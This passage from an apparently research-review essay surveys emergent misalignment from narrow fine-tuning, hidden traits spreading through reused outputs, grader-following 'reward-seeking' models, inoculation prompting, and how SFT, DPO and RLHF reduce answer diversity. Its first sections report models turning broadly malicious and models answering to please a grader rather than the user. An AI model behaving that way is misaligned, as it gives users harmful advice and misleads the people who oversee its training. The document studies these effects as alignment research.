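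Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same answers after adding a request for insecure code to each prompt, for instance for teaching purposes. This did not produce similar misalignment, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. They infer that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content. An assistant that gives a teacher insecure code on request is being helpful, but giving it to someone who wanted a working program suggests malice.

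Asking for answers as Python strings or in the JSON data format also made misalignment more common. This agrees with the calculation above, in which part of a habit is general and part depends on cues from the training context. A test that uses only ordinary chat could therefore miss much of the spread.

Betley and colleagues also used imitation, so their result has the same limitation as the warmth study. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, came closer to preference training. The OpenAI team repeated the effect with imitation and also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning. Another model graded o3-mini's answers to questions about code, health, law or car maintenance, and gave high rewards for inaccurate ones. Misalignment appeared outside those subjects, even though o3-mini received only a score for each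 answer it wrote and had no bad answers to copy.

This makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a product of imitation, but safety training affected the results of the two methods differently. In reinforcement learning, misalignment was much stronger in a version of the model without safety training than in the ordinary one. With imitation, safety training made no meaningful difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the starting model matters more when it generates its own training answers. Effect sizes from imitation studies may therefore not predict those in RLHF well. The graders in this experiment also applied written criteria instead of choosing between two answers, and they deliberately rewarded bad advice, which is more extreme than rewarding a pleasant tone.

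### Looking for the shared change

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the models. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared GPT-4o before and after it learned to give bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen. They then strengthened or weakened these features, measured the effect on the model's answers, and identified the ten with the strongest influence on misalignment.

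The most influential feature, called "toxic persona", normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues propose that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. Fine-tuning that rewards bad car advice would then strengthen the general habits of a malicious or sarcastic character, which also produce bad advice about money and marriage. The same could happen with a playful character who likes goblins, but Wang and colleagues did not look for one, and OpenAI reports no similar internal analysis of the goblins.

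Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer further evidence of a shared change. Narrow fine-tuning changed models' internal activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts in ways that had moderate to high overlap. Activity before fine-tuning also helped predict which test questions would later get misaligned answers, so the original model partly determines where a trait turns up.

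A model can learn a narrow habit despite its shared weights. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that models could learn a harmful task narrowly, but that the general solution was more stable and more efficient. In their research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they obtained the narrow solution by adding a KL penalty for changed behaviour in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions without showing misalignment.

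That result is good evidence that the lack of training data from other contexts matters. The network could learn a habit that depended on context, and it did so once training penalized the spread. Changing the training schedule alone seems to do less. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned on broad questions at a similar or lower training loss. Betley and colleagues likewise concluded that stopping training early would not reliably separate the wanted skill from the unwanted spread.

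Researchers disagree about how robust these effects are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning produced misalignment, but that small features of the data strongly affected it. Some apparent recoveries depended largely on response length. The study also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. Wang and colleagues' experiments still show that adjusting a feature can change behaviour, but these findings are a reason to doubt that the same feature explains every case.

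### When reused outputs carry a trait

Betley and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the suspected goblin feedback loop. They told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to some ordinary questions, most often when the questions were formatted like the training data. Numbers produced without an instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, led to little or no misalignment.

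The experiment shows that a disposition produced by a prompt can spread through training data to contexts without that prompt. Some of the numbers had unpleasant associations, such as 666, but none of the examples contained evil advice. Nerdy answers in a general fine-tuning collection would show their style much more openly. The experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how much of the goblin problem the mechanism caused. OpenAI also mentions a second route for the loop, through preference data. If both answers in a comparison come from a model that tends to mention goblins, annotators may have to choose between two answers that mention them.

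### Models that follow the grader

In another form of the stand-in problem, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking, a model learns to produce whatever its grader seems to reward. In one example, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A checkpoint from late in training reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

To measure the tendency, the team fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks with opposite claims. In one set, graders rewarded a coding feature f, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred its opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The team then compared how often the two copies used the feature:

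$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants }f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

A positive gap means the model's behaviour follows the grader rather than the other authority. The gap trended upwards across checkpoints of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In a validation test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit faulty rewards raised its gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 points.

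A model like this could bring a trait into any context where it expected the grader to approve. Comparing the two copies separates this behaviour from a fixed habit, because if a model has simply become playful, reversing the grader's stated preference should change little. But Højmark and colleagues tested coding style and honesty, not tone, so it is unknown whether the goblin habit would have passed the test.

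### Contrasting preference data

If the trait spreads because the preference data come from only one context, the obvious remedy is to add pairs that mark the trait as wrong in other contexts. For example, annotators could compare a playful answer and a plain answer to the same question, choosing the playful one under the Nerdy prompt and the plain one under the ordinary prompt.

A reward model that ignores the prompt cannot fit both choices. If it gives the playful answer a 90 per cent chance of winning under the Nerdy prompt, it must give that answer the same chance under the ordinary prompt, where it loses. With equal numbers of the two pairs, its best fit is to give each answer a 50 per cent chance. A reward model that uses the prompt can predict both choices correctly. If the training data contain only the Nerdy pairs, a reward model that ignores the prompt can fit them as well as one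 that uses it.

No published experiment appears to measure how well such pairs confine a tone or verbal habit. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of training. The KL penalty in the medical experiment served a similar purpose by discouraging change outside medicine. Fine-tuning on examples of both kinds has also worked. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained a special string and 6,000 secure programs whose prompts did not. The model gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned ones otherwise.

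Contrasting examples can teach a model when to show a trait, but the model may not learn the boundary developers wanted. The special string brought out misalignment in general, not only insecure code. To keep playfulness out of medical answers under the Nerdy prompt, developers would probably need to include examples of serious medical questions under that prompt.

Each context that needs its own judgements adds work, and somebody first has to think of that context and recognise the trait. Penalising any change outside the chosen domain removes the need to name each unwanted trait, but it also discourages useful changes there. The general solution is also more stable, which suggests that later training could undo the restriction.

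*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that diluting bad examples with harmless ones made models look aligned on standard tests, but the same broad misalignment returned when prompts contained certain cues. Mixing ordinary answers into playful training data could similarly remove goblins from most chats but leave them in chats that resemble the playful examples. This is a guess, because the study concerned misalignment rather than tone, but it gives developers a reason to test contexts that resemble the original training data as well as contexts that don't.

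Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two related approaches for warmth. One is to reward warmth and accuracy together. The other is to train on examples of warm but honest disagreement, perhaps from skilled therapists. They have not reported testing either approach, and they leave open whether these would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

### Auditing the reward

OpenAI's goblin audit needed no new training run because it compared existing answers. It also identified one reward among several, so developers had a specific one to remove.

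An audit could go further by changing only the trait. Using Ibrahim and colleagues' method of rewriting replies, auditors could remove the goblin from an answer while keeping the facts the same and the length similar, then have the reward model score both versions. Repeating this with prompts about films, tax and bereavement would show where the trait raises the score. These comparisons would separate the effect of goblins from the effect of the playful style in which they usually appear.

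Such an audit can show that a reward relies on a stand-in, but it can't predict how far a trait will spread. The Nerdy reward wasn't applied to ordinary conversations, so it could not have discouraged goblins there, no matter how it would have scored them. Developers also need to measure the trait in the trained model's answers outside the rewarded context.

Internal features may offer an earlier warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed incorrect answers into otherwise correct data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5 per cent of the answers wrong, while misalignment tests still gave zero. The method requires access to the model's internal activity and a trained sparse autoencoder. The researchers also acknowledge that knowing what kind of behaviour they were looking for made the task easier.

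### Filtering and retraining

Filtering reused outputs is the natural way to stop them from spreading a trait. OpenAI has not reported what its filter for creature words achieved on its own. A crude filter that deleted every answer mentioning a frog would have removed mostly good answers.

Wang and colleagues tested how clean the data must be by varying the proportion of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25 per cent for subtly wrong health advice and at 75 per cent for insecure code. These are not safe limits, because the toxic persona feature responded at much lower proportions, and the researchers note that other data-poisoning studies have changed models' behaviour with far less bad data.

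A filter also works only if the data contains something it can detect. The number sequences looked like routine data, and Tan and colleagues produced misalignment with answers that a filter for harmful advice would not have removed, because they only expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Retraining on good examples can quickly reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code on secure code for 35 small steps, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent. Training it on correct health advice instead, for the same number of steps, lowered the score to 0.5 per cent, but the model was then more likely to write insecure code than after training on secure code. On a wider range of tests, some bad behaviours remained above their original level after 180 steps.

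*An Emergent Mirage* gives reason to be cautious about quick recoveries. Its models at first seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but the lengths of the training responses explained most of that result. When the lengths were equalised, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. *Conditional misalignment* found that even after later training on helpful, honest and harmless answers, the misaligned behaviour could still appear when particular cues were present.

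### Asking for the trait during training

In inoculation prompting, developers keep the training answers unchanged but add an instruction to the training prompts that requests the unwanted trait. They remove the instruction after training. The model should learn to show the trait when asked, so its ordinary behaviour should change less.

Tan and colleagues showed this with mathematics answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model learned to write in capitals but almost never wrote in Spanish. Asking for capitals during training had the reverse effect. The Spanish instruction also weakened GPT-4.1's learning of capitals, but this did not happen with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B model.

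The method also limited emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code, reward exploitation or the unusual tastes, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. The meaning of the instruction mattered, because a similarly worded prompt without any reference to faulty code did not help with the insecure-code model.

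Tan and colleagues explain this in terms of surprise. If an instruction already makes Spanish likely, a Spanish answer gives training little to change. In a simplified model with one yes-or-no trait, training raises the trait's log-odds in proportion to 1 minus its current probability. At a probability of 2 per cent, that factor is 0.98. If the instruction raises the probability to 90 per cent, the factor falls to 0.10, so there is much less pressure on the model to change in general.

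Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings:

- **Programs written to pass only the visible test.** Although every training answer used this trick, two of four inoculation prompts produced a Qwen 2 model that solved more problems correctly than it had before training.
- **Restaurant reviews.** In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores. Telling Llama 3 8B to use that pattern during training recovered most of the accuracy it otherwise lost when the pattern reversed.
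- **Agreement in mathematics.** The user was always right in the training examples. Most instructions asserting this, or telling the model to act accordingly, reduced later agreement with wrong answers, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the trained task.
- **Rude but persuasive replies.** Four of five inoculation prompts reduced harassment compared with adding a safety instruction only after training.

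The restaurant experiment is the most relevant to faulty reward models, because the model learned to score text from a misleading cue. But the developers had to know about that cue to name it in the prompt, and less specific instructions worked less well.

The wording of the instruction could matter a great deal. For the mathematics task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user during training reduced praise afterward but usually did not reduce agreement with errors. Asking for compliments during training may therefore not prevent sycophancy more broadly, even though the two traits appear together.

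Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing instructions that elicit the unwanted trait before training. In four of their five tests, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it later worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, which used the Qwen 2 base model, no inoculation prompt elicited the programming trick before training, yet several worked. The surprise explanation therefore seems incomplete, unless the model learned to follow the instruction early in training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its inoculation prompts for misalignment often failed to elicit the bad behaviour, possibly because the models refused harmful requests.

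On clean data, inoculation caused no significant loss on the main tasks, though it weakened instruction-following after training on the Reddit replies. It made two of six models more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour on request. Preliminary results also suggested that its protection weakened with longer training in two of the settings.

The trait can still appear after the instruction is removed. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training, could bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. *Conditional misalignment* found similar hidden behaviour after inoculation and warns that the cues that trigger it may be hard to list in advance.

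Both inoculation papers used imitation, so neither tests the method under preference training. The goblin case suggests that the result may not carry over easily. OpenAI's Nerdy prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which the reward also encouraged. This is close to inoculation, yet the creature metaphors still spread. The prompt may have been too general, since it covered playfulness but didn't mention creatures. Long reinforcement learning may also have weakened the prompt's protective effect, or later training may have reused the answers without the prompt. An experiment would help separate these possibilities if it trained one model with an explicit request for creature metaphors and another with the original prompt, and kept both models' outputs out of later training data.

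## Does preference training itself reduce variety, or do earlier training steps?

Preference training can remove much of a model's variety, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sometimes removes most of it first. How much each step removes seems to depend largely on which answers the model imitated during SFT. For a while many people blamed RLHF alone, partly because of a well-known model that OpenAI had not actually trained with RLHF.

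### The mistake about text-davinci-002

In 2022 OpenAI offered developers both davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and text-davinci-002, a model that followed instructions. Janus compared them in *Mysteries of mode collapse* and found that text-davinci-002 often gave almost identical answers to the same prompt. When Janus entered "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there was no single answer to this question. It often assigned a probability above 99 per cent to a single next token. The base model's answers varied far more.

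Janus first suspected that the model had learned a stock reply to controversial questions. Other prompts made this explanation look too narrow. In one, the model continued an internet-forum-style story about a lawyer hired by an AI system, and the narrator kept leaving when the story had barely started. OpenAI's training examples probably contained few stories like that, so the model is unlikely to have copied the ending from them.

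A simpler test was to ask each model for a random integer between 0 and 100. The davinci model spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while the instruction-following model put far more on 97 than on other numbers. Its most likely answer changed with the wording of the prompt, but was usually 97, 33 or 42, and got between about 10 and 70 per cent of the probability. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, the model gave the highest number the most probability, and it's hard to see why any rater would have wanted that.

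Raising the temperature did not restore the missing variety. At 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense, but until then they still followed the usual template. Janus also edited answers partway through. After one edit added a sentence about people who mistake shadows for substance, the model continued sensibly from it but ended with exactly the same final sentence as before.

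Janus had attributed all this to RLHF, including in the post's original title. Several credible sources then told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. Janus added a correction, changed the title and apologised for spreading the error. By then Janus had discussed the model with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. OpenAI had mentioned in a side note that it trained the models it offered to developers on the same human feedback data, using a "similar but slightly different" method. That method turned out to be fine-tuning on highly rated answers, so people's judgements had shaped the model by determining which answers it imitated.

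Other researchers later tried the number prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the strong preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently spread its probability more widely than the fine-tuned models. They also had the older davinci model continue the lawyer story, and somebody left in six of its ten continuations. They concluded that these examples gave no reason to blame RLHF more than SFT.

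That was a fair criticism of the original claim, but RLHF may still reduce variety. The four prompts all asked for random numbers, and the answers reveal little about how varied a model's stories or opinions are. A model can be uncertain about the next token and still give similar final answers. For example, it might have many ways to continue each sentence of a story but end every story at a wedding. OpenAI also built text-davinci-002 on a newer base model than davinci, so some of the difference between them in the original comparison may have come from before fine-tuning.

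*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) examined 4,374 whole stories by three OpenAI models. Hamilton concluded that successive versions of GPT-3 had become less able to write as different authors would, and attributed this to overfitting during alignment training. But OpenAI disclosed little about how the versions differed, so comparing them can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT.

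### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk and colleagues could separate the effects of preference training from those of earlier steps because they trained their own summarisation models. Their RLHF model started from their SFT model, so any difference between the two came from the reinforcement learning. They did that step with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm, and used best-of-16 sampling as the control.

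RLHF did improve the summaries, according to GPT-4, which rated the RLHF model above the SFT model on both Reddit posts like those in training and news articles. It rated best-of-16 above both models. For instruction-following, the team used models from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, and RLHF beat both SFT and best-of-16 on every test set.

It is less clear whether RLHF also generalises better. Its advantage was clearest on the hardest new inputs, which were instructions with several connected steps. On an easier set of new instructions, all three methods lost about the same amount of quality, though RLHF and best-of-16 improved their win rates against SFT by about 3.5 per cent in direct comparisons. In a small check on 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference summary 24 per cent of the time and the SFT model's 8 per cent of the time, while human labellers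 preferred each model's summary to the reference 30 per cent of the time.

When the team sampled 16 summaries of the same post, the RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's, measured by both wording (EAD) and embedding distance. Their NLI scores did not differ meaningfully.

The team repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of open models, in five sizes. Here all three per-input measures fell sharply at every size. The embedding distances for the smallest and largest models show how differently the two kinds of diversity behaved:

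| Embedding distance in OPT models | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Same post, 125 million parameters | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Same post, 6.7 billion parameters | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Different posts, 125 million parameters | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Different posts, 6.7 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.73 |

At the largest size, RLHF removed 87 per cent of the variety among summaries of one post and none of the variety among summaries of different posts.

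The second result matters because Kirk and colleagues present their work as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes across-input mode collapse. In LLaMA, across-input diversity fell on two measures, but only slightly. The OPT results support the claim for smaller models, where embedding distance fell by 0.02 to 0.10, but not for the largest. Summaries are also a weak test of whether a model always sounds the same, because a summary of a post about a dog has to differ from one about a divorce, even if the model writes both in the same style.

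The best-of-N control also gave mixed results. With LLaMA, best-of-16 had across-input diversity similar to or higher than SFT's on the two measures that fell under RLHF, which suggests that the reward model's choices alone didn't cause the fall. With OPT, the team used best-of-64, which had slightly lower embedding distances than SFT at every model size. Diversity fell much more among answers to the same prompt, but the main per-input comparison leaves out best-of-16, so it doesn't show how much of that loss would have occurred if the reward model had only selected answers.

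A stronger KL penalty did not preserve diversity. The team trained LLaMA with β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Larger values generally produced worse summaries, as expected, but they also reduced per-input diversity. In theory, a very large β should leave the model almost identical to the more varied SFT model, so some of the lost diversity may have come from how PPO trained the model, and not only from the objective. Kirk and colleagues don't explain the result, and they tested it only on summarisation.

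All of Kirk and colleagues' diversity results come from summarisation. They suspect that their measures missed differences between the instruction-following models, but the SFT model for that task may instead have been so uniform that further RLHF could remove little variety. It had imitated answers from text-davinci-003, a single model that OpenAI had already trained with RLHF, whereas the summarisation SFT model had imitated summaries by many different people. Kirk and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they did not compare the diversity of their SFT models with that of the base models. Their experiment shows that RLHF can remove variety that remains after SFT, but not how much SFT had already removed.

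### Olmo 3 after each stage

Karouzos and colleagues filled that gap by starting their measurements at the base model. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, usually sampling 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. The versions belong to three lines of models that all descend from the same base:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
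- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their SFT data included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, among other sources.
- **RL-Zero** models skipped SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The next table gives the average embedding distance after each stage as a percentage of the base model's:

| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
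|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93 |

The Think line lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety during SFT and another 4 per cent during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues report that Instruct lost 38 per cent during SFT and 23 per cent during DPO. The final stage restored a little variety in Think and removed a little more in Instruct.

These figures cover only per-input diversity, and some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which is no loss to anyone.

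Most of Think's loss of variety came before preference training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the two teacher models, whose answers were probably too similar. The loss ranged from 45 per cent on instructions with strict format requirements to 80 per cent on a set of news summaries.

Instruct's averages hide large differences between tasks. DPO removed 63 per cent of the base model's variety when the task was to predict what a program would output, and 53 per cent on one of the news summarisation sets. On school mathematics it increased variety by 21 per cent. On the tasks where people are most likely to want different answers, SFT was responsible for most of the loss even in this line:

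| Instruct's loss, as a percentage of the base model's variety | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about contested values (PRISM) | 65 | 11 |
| Varied requests from real users (WildBench) | 61 | 2 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 49 | 9 |

DPO still mattered for PRISM. It had less variety to work with there, and it removed about a third of what SFT had left.

### What the Olmo 3 comparison cannot separate

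The developers of the Instruct line took the Think model after its SFT stage and fine-tuned it again on the Instruct data, rather than starting from the base model. Variety therefore fell to 38 per cent of the base model's in the first round of SFT, rose to 62 per cent in the second, and fell to 39 per cent during DPO. The reported 38 per cent "loss" at Instruct's SFT stage is relative to the base model. Relative to the Think model it started from, that stage increased variety by more than half.

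The same training method reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another, which makes the SFT data look more important. But the datasets differed in more than the number of teachers. The Instruct data also omitted written reasoning and added examples in which the model calls outside tools. Retraining an already narrowed model may also have its own effect. Karouzos and colleagues claim only that the timing of the collapse varies with the data, and they call for direct experiments on data composition. One such experiment would fine-tune two copies of the base model on the same prompts, one with answers from two teachers and the other with answers from ten.

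The DPO stages differed too. Instruct's preference data included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Its larger loss of variety during DPO could come from this data, from the greater variety that remained after SFT, or from both. Karouzos and colleagues favour the second explanation. If a model's answers are already nearly identical, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair will both resemble what it already writes, and DPO will have little left to suppress.

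Overlap between the training data and the tests is a smaller concern. It was negligible for nine of the 15 tasks and ranged from 7 to 30 per cent for the other six, but the pattern was similar in both groups.

RL-Zero does not test learning from preferences, so its apparent evidence that reinforcement learning hardly affects variety may not extend to preference training. It used a verifiable reward and no KL penalty. A reward for a correct sum does not depend on how the model explains it, whereas a reward model fitted to people's choices also scores the wording.

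Most RL-Zero models also changed little in quality. A judge model comparing stories preferred the RL-Zero versions to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred those from the finished Think and Instruct models 97 per cent of the time. A model that still writes much as it did before training will keep most of its variety.

The 93 per cent average conceals large differences between tasks. It includes a version rewarded for following instructions, which kept about 99 per cent of the base model's variety on average, although its embedding distance roughly doubled on the program-output task and fell by 45 per cent on Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. Another version, trained with more general rewards, lost half its embedding distance on Alpaca and beat the base model in 77 per cent of comparisons there. The instruction-following version lost almost as much variety on Alpaca while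 winning only 33 per cent of its comparisons, which weakens the case that reinforcement learning narrows answers once it makes them noticeably better. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the Vendi score, an effective number of different answers, fell only from 2.2 to 2.0 for both versions.

### Studies that blame different steps

According to Karouzos and colleagues, earlier studies attributed the loss of variety to different training stages: DPO for stories, the reward step for creative tasks, and SFT for reasoning. One study found that SFT had little effect. These findings may be compatible, because the Olmo 3 measurements show that the stage with the largest loss can change with the task as well as the data.

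The answer can also depend on the kind of variety researchers measure. In *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) distinguish variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its complete answers. They followed a series of models through controlled fine-tuning and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two kinds of variety differently.

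Variety in a model's next-token probabilities can differ from variety in its whole answers. Suppose a model recommends the same film every time but has ten equally likely ways to begin the recommendation. Its predictions for the first word are varied, but every answer gives the same advice. Another model might begin every answer with "I recommend" and then choose evenly among ten films. Most of its tokens are predictable, yet it gives ten different recommendations. Researchers who measure next-token probabilities could therefore attribute a loss of variety to a different training step than researchers who measure whole answers, even if both examine the same models.

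### The effect of the prompt's format

Developers usually place a user's message inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A base model normally receives plain text. If researchers compare a base model on plain text with an assistant using a chat template, they change the format as well as the training.

Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (Yun and colleagues, 2025), which found that chat templates themselves cause diversity collapse. Janus had noticed something similar with text-davinci-002. When the prompt looked like a Python session and called for a random integer, the model's numbers became fairly evenly spread, even more so than davinci's. The same code worked much less well inside a chat.

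This suggests that the model could still vary its answers after fine-tuning. It may have learned to answer narrowly when a prompt looked like a request to an assistant. In that case, training teaches the model to answer narrowly, and the template triggers that behavior. This would also explain some disagreement between studies, because two teams could measure different amounts of variety in the same model if only one used the template.

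Karouzos and colleagues also tested the effect of format by making the Think models skip their written reasoning, starting each answer with an empty reasoning section. On most tasks, this barely affected variety. In school mathematics, for example, the finished model's embedding distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it. They conclude that no task showed a recovery in variety and that the collapse is in the model's weights.

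That conclusion is too strong for summaries. Skipping the reasoning raised the finished model's embedding distance on all three summarisation sets. It rose from 0.16 to 0.32 for Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 and from 0.09 to 0.17 on the other two sets. The summaries also got worse. A judge preferred the model's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries 38 per cent of the time with the reasoning and 13 per cent without it. The extra variety may have been mostly variety among poor summaries, but format clearly affected the measurement.

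### Too much variety

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model shows whether variety has fallen, but not whether the base model had the right amount. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) presents fine-tuning as a remedy for both mode collapse and over-dispersion, or excessive variety.

Suppose 90 per cent of a population prefers tea and 10 per cent prefers coffee, and a model has to answer as a randomly chosen member. If it says tea 60 per cent of the time, its answers are too varied. Fine-tuning that raised the share of tea answers to 90 per cent would make the model more accurate, but a diversity measure would record a loss. The Vendi score, for example, would fall from 1.96 to 1.38 if the embedding model treated the two answers as unrelated.

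Fine-tuning does not have to make answers more alike. In principle, a model that learns to imitate a varied set of answers should become about as varied as that set. Consistent with this, the second round of SFT in the Instruct line raised variety from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's.

### How much of the loss comes from preferences?

The Olmo 3 results give a rough estimate of DPO's direct share of the lost variety. The finished Think model lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety, and DPO removed 4 of those 62 points, or about 6 per cent of the loss. The finished Instruct model lost 66 per cent, and DPO removed 23 of those points, or about 35 per cent of the loss. In both lines, SFT left the model with much less variety than the base.

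RLHF had a far larger effect in the experiments by Kirk and colleagues, where it removed 69 to 87 per cent of the embedding distance that remained after SFT in the OPT models. DPO removed about 11 per cent of what remained in Think and 37 per cent in Instruct. The experiments differed in too many ways to show that PPO reduces variety more than DPO. Kirk and colleagues trained on a single task, sampled at a higher temperature, and began with human-written summaries, which probably matter a good deal because they left the SFT model with more variety to lose.

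The order of the stages also affects how much of the loss each one appears to cause. Suppose DPO tends to bring any model down to about 35 per cent of the base model's variety. It would then remove only 3 points if SFT had already reduced the model to 38 per cent, but 27 points if SFT had left it at 62 per cent. These invented losses are close to the actual ones, which were 4 points for Think and 23 for Instruct, and the two lines finished at similar levels. The small loss during Think's DPO stage is therefore poor evidence that DPO is harmless. There can't be one fixed level for every task, though, because DPO slightly increased variety on three of Think's mathematics and coding tasks. Applying DPO directly to the Olmo 3 base model would show its effect without SFT, but none of the 13 versions were trained that way.

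Preferences can also affect variety before preference training starts. OpenAI selected training answers for text-davinci-002 by their ratings, and some of Instruct's SFT data came from GPT models that had already been through RLHF. A model that imitates such answers may inherit narrowness that preferences caused, but a stage-by-stage count will include it in SFT's share. How often this happens is unknown, so DPO's direct share could understate the full influence of preferences.

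For a developer, the direct share is still the more useful figure, because it indicates how much variety skipping preference training would preserve. In the Think line, skipping it would have preserved almost none, since the model had 38 per cent of the base model's variety both after SFT and at the end of training.

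## Why does optimising for preferences concentrate a model's answers?

At the small values of β that developers often use, the exact solution to the RLHF objective can give nearly all the probability to very few answers. Under this solution, when a slight majority of raters prefer one answer, the model gives it almost every time. Answers that the reference model rarely gave can stay rare even if raters like them as much as common ones, and raters who favour familiar text would make common answers more common still. Training does not always reach this solution, and in some experiments models have lost much more variety than the mathematics predicts.

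### The solution to the RLHF objective

Consider a single prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y. The objective is then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The reward r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), so the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}$$

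Dividing the numerator by its total over all answers, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum when π equals π*. The best model therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this in much the same way in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

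Z cancels when one compares two answers:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The odds between two answers therefore depend only on their odds under the reference model, the gap between their rewards, and β. The number of other good answers doesn't affect these odds.

### A 60 to 40 split among raters

Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion. The reference model outputs coffee and tea equally often, and 60 per cent of raters prefer coffee. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers coffee, log(60/40), or about 0.405. A reward model fitted perfectly to unlimited comparisons would learn this gap. Because the reference model's odds are even, the trained model's odds for coffee are 60/40 raised to the power 1/β.

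| β | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

The model's answers match the raters' split only at β = 1. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, only about one in 3,300 answers is tea.

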